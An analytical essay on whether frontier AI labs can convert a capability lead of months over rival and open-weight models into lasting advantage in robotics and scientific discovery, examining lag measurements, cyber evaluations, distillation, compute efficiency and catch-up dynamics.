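# Whether frontier AI labs can turn a capability lead of months into durable advantage in robotics and scientific discovery

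## The claim, and what would count as a lasting advantage

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models that are at or near the best yet made. Their best models are some months ahead of their followers', and people who study the business disagree about how much that lead is worth. By one argument, it is worth fairly little in coding assistants, because a cheaper model soon does the job nearly as well. In robotics and scientific discovery it may be worth a great deal, because whoever succeeds first could gain patents, data, factories or a market position that a rival can't overcome just by training an equally good model.

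### What the labs sell, and what a lead is

The labs mostly sell access to their models. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, says the company earns money from consumer and workplace subscriptions, advertising and shopping inside ChatGPT, and usage-based access through an API. An API lets another company's software send text to the model and get text back, and customers usually pay per token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Friar puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025.

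The models behind these products are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, or not at all. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training), run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Open weights alone don't make a model fully open source. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the standard definition requires. For a customer, the practical difference between open-weight and closed models is price. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25.

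A capability lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that this can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or forward, as the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are usually backward measurements, since the forward lead has to be forecast. For example, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a backward measurement to put the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. A lab deciding whether to start a robot programme would much rather have the forward figure, because that is how long it has before the follower reaches its current level.

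The size of a lab's lead also depends on which follower it is measured against. The figures mostly compare closed models as a group with open-weight ones, but a lab's nearest rival is usually another closed lab. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, count at least three companies that have stayed at the frontier with models that behave similarly. A lab could be four months ahead of every open-weight model but two weeks ahead of its closest competitor, and for some purposes only the two-week lead would matter.

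### The argument in four premises

Laid out in order, with the conclusion as the last item, the argument goes like this:

1. The leading labs are half a year to a year ahead of their followers.
2. In coding, followers soon become good enough, and customers can switch to them quickly.
3. In robotics and science, an early start can leave assets that outlast the lead.
4. So the lead is worth most in robotics and science.

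Nobody seems to have set out all four in one place. The parts come from people with different purposes, and the closest to a full account is Abramovitch's *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (2026). Abramovitch argues that the labs should keep their best models in-house and run businesses with them, because open competitors catch up in 6 to 12 months, switching costs are low, and most firms would rather pay much less for slightly less intelligence. Abramovitch also argues that some kinds of edge lose value when shared. If two firms have the same trading insight, for example, the total profit from it shrinks before they split it. Abramovitch's main example is quantitative trading, followed by pharmaceuticals, and the paper doesn't mention robotics.

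Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, also supports the first premise. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that open models trailed the leaders by a steady gap of about six months, and that a future lag of six to nine months was most likely. That forecast already seems slightly too high, at least for models the public can use, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

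Several writers support the second premise. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, argues that open models need only be good enough, and that a four-month lead matters less once a cheaper model can already do the job. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call switching providers "a configuration change". Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling a model's output comes unusually close to the conditions of the Bertrand paradox, in which two firms sell the same product and each can serve the whole market. If one charges more than the product costs to make, the other can take all its customers by charging slightly less, and this undercutting continues until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Customers do seem to be shopping around. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reported in July that companies increasingly route work to cheaper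 models.

The clearest source for the third premise is Hsu (2026), an investor who wrote *Frontier Systems for the Physical World* for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hsu identifies robot learning, autonomous science and new human-machine interfaces as fields close enough to language and code to borrow their methods, but different enough to need a lot of extra work. Hsu calls that distance "a natural moat against fast-following". In *The Shelf Life of Intelligence*, the blogger jigarkdoshi expects labs and their partners to use their strongest models to take the most valuable scientific discoveries first, then open those models to everyone else once the frontier has moved on. Sally Epstein, an entrepreneur in residence at Cambridge Innovation Capital, gives the commercial motive. The old wage bill limits what a company will pay for AI that replaces office work, but no such limit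 applies to a new drug.

The argument needs a moat that protects frontier labs, but Hsu's protects whoever does the extra work, and many of the robot models in that essay come from specialists such as Physical Intelligence and Generalist. The distance that holds followers off could also stop a frontier lab's lead in language and code from carrying over. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes robotics as only weakly coupled to frontier models so far, though it allows that a sufficiently capable model might change this. The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that being ahead in general-purpose models puts a lab ahead in the other field too. That premise is more doubtful for robots than for, say, mathematics.

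### Why the labs might need somewhere new to be ahead

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, April 2026) starts with the tasks that bring in money. OpenAI and Anthropic have a very large lead with business customers in coding and in terminal tasks, where the model works through a computer's text command line. But open-weight models are close behind in performance on these same tasks. Public code is plentiful, and a program can check automatically whether code works, which suits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

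Fast followers, often Chinese, also pay much less for training environments, which are practice tasks with a built-in way of scoring the result. The leading American labs pay enormous sums for new ones, and the followers buy them later. Lambert thinks that people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs, overlook this.

Many customers would happily switch to a cheaper equivalent, so if coding ability levels off, a large part of the labs' enterprise revenue would depend on customer relationships, inertia and better product design. To keep growing as they have, the labs need a visible edge in something, so they must keep "reinventing" the frontier. But the new areas Lambert has in mind are accounting, law and healthcare, where office work requires expertise and private data. Other people have suggested robotics and scientific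 discovery, and a lab could follow Lambert's logic for years without working on either.

Six weeks later, in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert leaned toward the opposite view. Lambert wrote that people who depend on coding agents for their work "will always pay more for the best", and would pay $2,000 a month for one. If extra intelligence ever stopped being useful, Lambert argued, the labs could compete on speed or efficiency instead. Open models would win a different market, made up of companies that find a model good enough for one narrow task, set it up once and leave it alone.

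These two positions are compatible if the market splits between customers who notice small improvements, such as people who work through an agent all day, and customers who don't, such as firms that use a model to sort invoices. We don't know how big the first group is or how long it will keep noticing. If it is big, premise 2 fails for the customers who pay most, and labs have a less urgent reason to seek an advantage in other fields. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) argues similarly that, for large accounts, benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months but switching costs do not fade in the same way.

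A third view is that a lead is useful mainly for building a bigger lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core business plan is AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to rivals without it. If that plan succeeded, premise 1 would be false because the gap would widen rather than close. In June, Lambert called claims that AI improving AI would create an unassailable advantage "overblown".

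### A test for durable advantage

Suppose every rival matched the lab's model tomorrow. The lab's durable advantage is whatever it would still have that keeps earning money or keeping rivals out. Cash already in the bank doesn't show that an advantage is durable, because any profitable lead leaves some.

The premium for the best coding agent mostly disappears under this test, because it came from being ahead. But the lab keeps some advantage from what builds up around the model inside a customer's business. Narayanan and Kapur list memory, document collections, custom skills and workflows, all of which the customer would have to recreate after leaving. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for products than for bare API access. A trading edge fails the test almost completely. A patented drug molecule does well, because a rival with the same model might find the same molecule but can't sell it until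 the patent runs out.

Robot data is a harder case. If its only use was to train a model that rivals have now matched, it is worth little. If the lab's robots are collecting more of it every day in warehouses where rivals have no robots, the lab still has an advantage. Whether that advantage is durable depends mainly on how much time and money a rival with an equally good model would need to rebuild what the lab has. Five years would make it durable, but three months hardly would.

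An asset counts only if the lead produced it and the lab holds it. The first condition rules out Microsoft's existing office-software customers, for example. Under the second, if a drug company owns the molecule and paid the lab by the token, the durable advantage belongs to the drug company, so the form of the contract matters a great deal in science. Friar expects licensing and "IP-based agreements" (deals over intellectual property) to share in the value of discoveries, while Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, thinks offering free software in return for drug royalties is a non-starter.

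It is possible to make money without any durable advantage. Let *p* be the extra profit a lab earns each month because it is ahead, *T* the number of months it stays ahead, and *A* the value of what it still holds afterwards. Ignoring interest, the lead is worth

*pT* + *A*.

Premise 2 is that *pT* is small in coding, and Premise 3 is that *A* can be large in robotics and science. The conclusion needs more than that because it compares the two totals, and a large enough *p* in coding could be worth more than a patent that arrives in ten years. A lab that renewed its lead with every release could collect *p* indefinitely. But staying ahead is expensive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. They also recall EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put its scanner revenue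 back into staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

### Objections, and the questions to ask

There are four reasons to doubt the argument. First, rivals can copy quickly. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Second, open-weight models limit what a leader can charge and give every robot maker and drug company a usable substitute. Third, physical testing is slow enough that a lead of months can run out before a single clinical trial ends. Fourth, firms that own the complementary assets an invention needs to earn money, such as factories, trial capacity and sales channels, may keep most of the gain.

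Slow testing is unusual because it delays the follower as well. A lab that enters trials six months before its rivals may still be six months ahead when the trials end, even if the rivals' models caught up long before. Whether that head start is worth anything depends on what the lab has secured for itself in the meantime.

Anyone judging the argument for a particular field has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest moot:

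1. How far ahead is the lab, and ahead of whom?
2. How many months, counting from today, will rivals need to catch up?
3. Does a better general-purpose model actually make the work in this field go better?
4. Can the lab finish something valuable in the time it has, or at least get far enough that the slow steps protect it?
5. What would it still hold once rivals had matched the model, and what would they have to spend to rebuild it?
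6. Does the lab own that thing, or does a partner or customer?
7. Is it worth more than the lab would have earned by putting the same people and computing power into selling coding agents?

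## Measuring the lead in months

A follower's lag on a test is the number of days between the date a leading model first matched or beat its score and the date the follower achieved it. Published estimates for a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, range from six weeks to more than five months because people use different tests and different rules for what counts as matching a score.

### From a score to a date

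Most estimates start from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from more than 50 of them. As scaling01 explains, the ECI relies on item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. On a benchmark of difficulty *D*, a model with capability *C* should score

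1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the scores it has, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. GPT-5 is at 150 on this scale.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the other common measure, the Intelligence Index, which combines a weighted set of tests into a score from 0 to 100. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, according to scaling01, who regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, and 44 on the version covered by WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking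 as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) in June. The firm has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* (a Japanese page comparing open-weight models) describes as another item response theory estimate.

For example, Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its ECI is 151.4 in Epoch AI's June scores. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with an ECI of 153.4. Kimi K2.6 is therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

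But Kimi K2.6 was still two points short of Gemini 3 Pro. Its score of 151.4 was about a point above that of the previous leader, GPT-5 Pro, which came out on 7 October with 150.5. Counting from that date gives a lead of 195 days. A straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 151.4 around 20 October, so six months is probably the fairest estimate. This estimate is imprecise, since Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.6 to 158.0.

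### Closed models over open-weight ones

Epoch AI resolves this uncertainty in favor of open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. They counted the open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This method produced the four-month average, which corresponds to 8 ECI points.

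Requiring a strictly higher best estimate increased the measured lead from four months to six. That stricter rule seems closer to what most people mean by catching up. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months, or about 7 points. That average covered almost three years and the newer average covers five months, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that the gap is widening.

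Raschka measures lag on the Progress Index by counting back from the day a model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The 93-day figure for 3 December is larger only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so a figure taken at launch understates its usual lag. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem.

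A single release can also change the measured lead a lot. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind in April 2026. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, was 130 days behind.

### The first lab over the second

None of this shows how far the best lab is ahead of the next-best one. To estimate that lead, Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest run, at 98 days, and the median for the 17 models that have led since GPT-4 is about seven weeks. These are forward leads, which run from a model's release until another model overtakes it, so they can only be measured in hindsight.

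A model's lead ends, though, when any better model appears, including one from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, but OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. In 2025 it stayed first for 216 days, from o3's release on 16 April until Gemini 3 Pro appeared on 18 November. It did this by releasing new models, and rivals needed less time to pass any single one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, overtook GPT-5 after 103 days. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, which is too close to call a lead.

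The top labs were still nearly level in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than eight weeks old.

### Unreleased models over released ones

The comparisons so far cover models that outsiders can use or at least test, but a lab can use a model in its own research as soon as it works. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much difference this could make. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April as part of its Glasswing project. Converting Anthropic's own index gives Mythos Preview an ECI of about 161. Claude Fable 5, which has the same score, went on general sale on 9 June, 105 days after staff got access to Mythos Preview.

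Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Its weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release but 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The lag was therefore about five months measured from public release, but could have been more than eight months measured from internal use.

That is an upper figure. The February version may have been weaker, since Epoch AI notes that an earlier Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the April version was much better. Trailing labs also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the labs' delays adds to the lead. In scaling01's view, American labs' longer safety testing could add a month to it.

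Outsiders usually learn about such models late or not at all, so nobody can average this lead the way Epoch AI averages the others. This lead is the one that matters for Abramovitch's plan to keep the best models in-house.

### How the measure goes wrong

A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its score more than its ability. If a follower does worse when the questions are secret, that is a sign of such tuning. Across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, the lag is the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model crosses the same one. In 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

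Tuning may not explain all of that difference. People who run private tests often send open-weight models to outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Some of the private tests also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to questions in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, which would make the closed models' lead look longer than it is. The three reasoning benchmarks in the set, where the gap is widest, are all private, so it is hard to tell whether secrecy or subject matter explains the wider gap. These are reasons to lower the estimate of eight to ten months somewhat, but I wouldn't expect them to bring it down to four.

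Saturated tests can cause a different error by hiding a lead. Once two models get nearly everything right, the test can't show which is better. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The head start promised to cyber defenders seemed to have gone within a month. But both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them. On harder ones that appeared later, Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). A gap that shrinks as scores approach 100% and reopens on a new test was probably there all along. Old tests have the same problem over longer periods, and SemiAnalysis compares models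 era by era, using the tests that defined the frontier at the time.

The measured gap depends on the index, even when no benchmark is saturated. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, was about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI, by scaling01's estimates. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights were released. The Intelligence Index gives heavy weight to agent and coding tasks, which Kimi K3 does well. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

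A single average can hide changes in the lag for years. The AI vendor Doubleword calculated the lag on 18 Artificial Analysis measures and found that the average stayed almost flat at just under five months. Doubleword's *Prediction* reports that the coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew moderately. A vendor's blog post is thin evidence, but if the pattern is right, it strengthens the case for looking beyond coding, because the lead is shortest in the field where the labs now earn so much of their money.

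### Cybersecurity, the best-measured single field

Governments care about hacking ability, so cybersecurity has better measurements than any other field. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that take a long chain of steps to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks. On the long attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

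Epoch AI's separate cyber index gives a similar figure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The most serious abilities may take longer to spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. Amodei has an obvious stake in the question, but a test of Kimi K3 by NIST, the US standards agency, points the same way. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 produced no exploits that let an attacker run code of their choice on the target machine, while the most capable models averaged 20.

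AISI had warned that its July figure didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. By December, one open-weight model had reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four to five months.

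### A past level or today's distance

Two official assessments of GLM-5.2 can both be right, though they sound incompatible. AISI put it four to seven months behind the frontier, which seems close, while CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. AISI estimated how long ago the frontier was at GLM-5.2's level. CAISI compared the model with the current frontier, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had advanced a long way in the intervening months.

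Converting a lag in months into a difference in capability requires knowing how fast the frontier is advancing. Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months to data on task length, which is how long a person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. If the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, then 4.4 months of progress multiplies it by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. With the four-month doubling time that scaling01 uses for software, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. So the difference in what the models can do can grow even when the lag in months stays constant.

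Which measure to use depends on the decision. A company with a fixed job, such as sorting invoices, needs to know when a cheap model will reach the level the job requires, which it can estimate roughly from the lag in months. Someone choosing a model for a problem that no model has solved cares about today's distance. In the formula *pT* + *A*, the lag in months goes into *T*, while the distance mostly affects *p*, the extra profit per month, because customers pay more for work the follower's model can't do.

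Strictly, though, *T* should be based on the forward lead, which can be longer than the backward one. In July, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and expected them to reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The trends for the two fastest Chinese labs pointed to late December. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have reached that level before either date. If it also scores above Fable 5 on the ECI, as it does on the Progress Index, the forward lead was at most seven months. That is much less than 11 months but clearly more than the four-month average Epoch AI published in May.

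### Where the first premise holds

The first premise, that the leading labs are half a year to a year ahead, no longer holds between the first lab and the second. OpenAI has held first place for more than half a year at a stretch, but by replacing its own models. On Epoch AI's scores, another lab passed each leading model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro within three and a half months.

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones depends on the test. On general indexes it is about three to six months, which is shorter than the premise assumes except under the strictest rule. In cybersecurity it is four to seven months, around the bottom of the premise's range. On private benchmarks, including research-level mathematics, it is eight to ten months, well within that range. A lab's unreleased models are probably also more than half a year ahead of the best open-weight models at least some of the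 time, though the evidence is mainly the dates for one model.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how many months the lead is in robotics and laboratory science. The closest evidence in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, is a test of spatial reasoning based on photos of IKEA furniture assembly, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. Doing well on this test doesn't show that a model can assemble furniture, and robot-control rankings need separate treatment. A lab that enters robotics or drug discovery to escape open-weight competitors may have a lead of half a year. If its main competitor there is another frontier lab, it should plan on a lead of roughly one to three months.

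## Estimating how fast rivals catch up

A measured lag shows how quickly followers matched existing models. Estimating how quickly they will match the next model, or a product other than a chatbot, requires some understanding of how they copy. Followers copy most easily when the leader sells access to its model, which the maker of a robot or a new drug may never do.

### What followers can copy

Distillation probably helps followers most. Strictly, it means training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. A closed model's customers usually get only the finished text, so followers train on that instead.

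Rivals don't need very much of a leading model's output to distill it. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, which could have given it 100 billion tokens.

How much capability distillation transfers depends on the size of the student model. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower get close to a leader's general ability with several times less compute, and that it saves much more compute if the follower wants only one narrow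 skill.

A model also needs a lot of its own trial and error to reason well on many kinds of task, so a follower needs training environments. Lambert pointed out that followers buy these later and for less. The wait adds to the lag, though nobody seems to have published how long it is.

A follower without access to the leader's model can still rebuild a method from public hints. Outsiders at first knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, and not its exact architecture, loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or training techniques. Working from that outline, an academic team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using roughly half the compute. On proteins from the prediction contest CASP14, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

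DeepMind published the missing details on 15 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. So without those details, it took seven months to build a clearly worse system. Anyone who started after that day could skip most of the guesswork.

Sometimes the most useful thing rivals can learn from a new capability is that it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic needed about two weeks. Even if that is true, the real lag was longer, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

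Followers also learn from papers and new hires, but so do leaders. A frontier lab can read DeepSeek's papers as soon as anyone else can. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller firms such as Mistral, but others leave universities for the big labs, and the leaders pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Papers and job moves therefore probably do less than distillation to close the gap.

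### Whether copying is getting faster

SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that open models have caught up twice as fast in each new era. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

The halving depends partly on the choice of model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is about 70% of 8.5 months rather than half. The series is also very short, with only three eras.

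This comparison measures the time until an open model matches the *first* closed model of an era. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead of DeepSeek when it matched o1-preview. Matching scores also don't always mean equal usefulness. SemiAnalysis staff prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

Another halving would bring the catch-up time down to two or three months. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, not counting the time a follower spends working out what to train. To catch up faster than that, followers would probably have to start before the leader's release or adapt a model they already had. For general-purpose models, five to eight months looks like a safer starting estimate than extrapolating the trend.

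### Compute and technique

A rival that copies a method still needs chips to run it on. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. Those two firms still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they evidently had to do a lot of their own research to find out what works. Some innovations also give bigger gains in bigger training runs, which favors whoever has the most compute.

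Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and doesn't expect the gap between American and Chinese labs to narrow much over the next two or three years. Export controls limit China's supply of chips, though its labs can smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening.

It's possible to estimate how much of a leader's performance comes from compute and how much from technique. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted the equation

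ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder.

Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is the training compute. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term captures a firm's own technique, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model.

Dividing any of the last three terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69, so a given score took about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5) in late 2024 than in early 2023, whoever trained the model.

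The paper finds a 61-fold spread in compute efficiency between developers. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient, needed only about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. This spread appears mainly among smaller models, and it doesn't show that a frontier lab's secrets make it 61 times as efficient. By the same conversion, OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about 9 times, but the margins of error are so wide that neither firm has a clear advantage. The paper counts any teacher models a firm used as part of its "technique", so some of the measured advantage may come from distillation.

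At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, used about 5,000 times as much compute. That increase alone would more than account for the rise in score. Luck or experimentation also seems to matter, because models from the same firm differed 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. So a follower that learned all of a rival's methods still couldn't count on matching the rival's best model.

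The study leaves out reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about how much technique matters in the newest models, where reinforcement learning plays a larger part. Its compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, but the pattern held without them.

By a rough calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to match today's leader, which would take about two years at the study's pace of shared progress. Actual lags are much shorter, so distillation, the follower's own technique and growth in its own compute must be closing most of the gap. In a field where distillation isn't possible, a follower short of compute could be much further behind than in chatbots.

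Private data can slow followers in a similar way. A follower can gather public code, but not the records of experiments that only the leader has run. If the leader sells access to a model trained on those records, the follower can use distillation to copy some of what the model learned from them. If the leader sells only a finished product, the follower may have to repeat the experiments.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

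Models across the field are converging in their ratings on LM Arena, a popular site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the 50th-ranked model shrank by 66%.

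Developers also improved most where they were weakest. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points. Roughly speaking, one release removes about half of an unusual weakness, and two releases remove about three-quarters if the rival does not improve.

Some strengths and weaknesses lasted, however. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer stayed on the same side of its expected level in every quarter. The authors don't claim that competition caused the convergence. A simpler reason for caution is that people voting on chat answers may stop noticing improvements long before models stop improving.

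Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show mathematically why a gap can close on one measure and persist on another. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of hardware and methods. Suppose that a leader's effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year and a follower's by a smaller factor *a*. If both start at *C*₀, and *P* is performance as a function of effective compute, the gap after *t* years is

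*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀).

If *P* has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, both models approach it and the gap shrinks to nothing. If *P* has no ceiling, the gap closes only when *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. (This second result also needs *P* to grow fairly smoothly.)

For example, suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. A follower that gets 99% of steps right will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time, and a leader that gets 99.5% right will finish it 95% of the time. After both cut their error rates tenfold, they finish it 99.0% and 99.5% of the time, so the difference almost disappears. But the longest task that each can finish half the time is 69 steps for the follower and 138 for the leader at first, and 693 and 1,386 later.

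So a customer with a ten-step job no longer has any reason to pay the leader more, but customers who profit from ever longer tasks have as much reason as before.

When only the best performer is rewarded, even a tiny gap can decide who wins. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model, and a patent race would be similar. Even where performance has a ceiling, the gap usually widens before it shrinks, and the leader could make most of its money during that time. Secret techniques and private data would slow the follower further. But as long as the field shares some progress, the follower still catches up eventually.

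### AI that speeds up the leader's own research

If a lab's models speed up its research, followers have a faster target to chase. Let *g* be the follower's distance behind, counted in months of progress at the old speed. Suppose that the leader now moves at *s* times that speed and the follower at *f* times. After *t* months, the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has by then is

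(*g* + (*s* − *f*)*t*) / *f*.

Faster progress lengthens a lab's lead only to the extent that its followers don't speed up too. If a lab is six months ahead of a rival and only the leader doubles its speed, it will be 18 months ahead after a year. If both double their speed, the lead shrinks to three months, because the rival covers the same distance in half the time.

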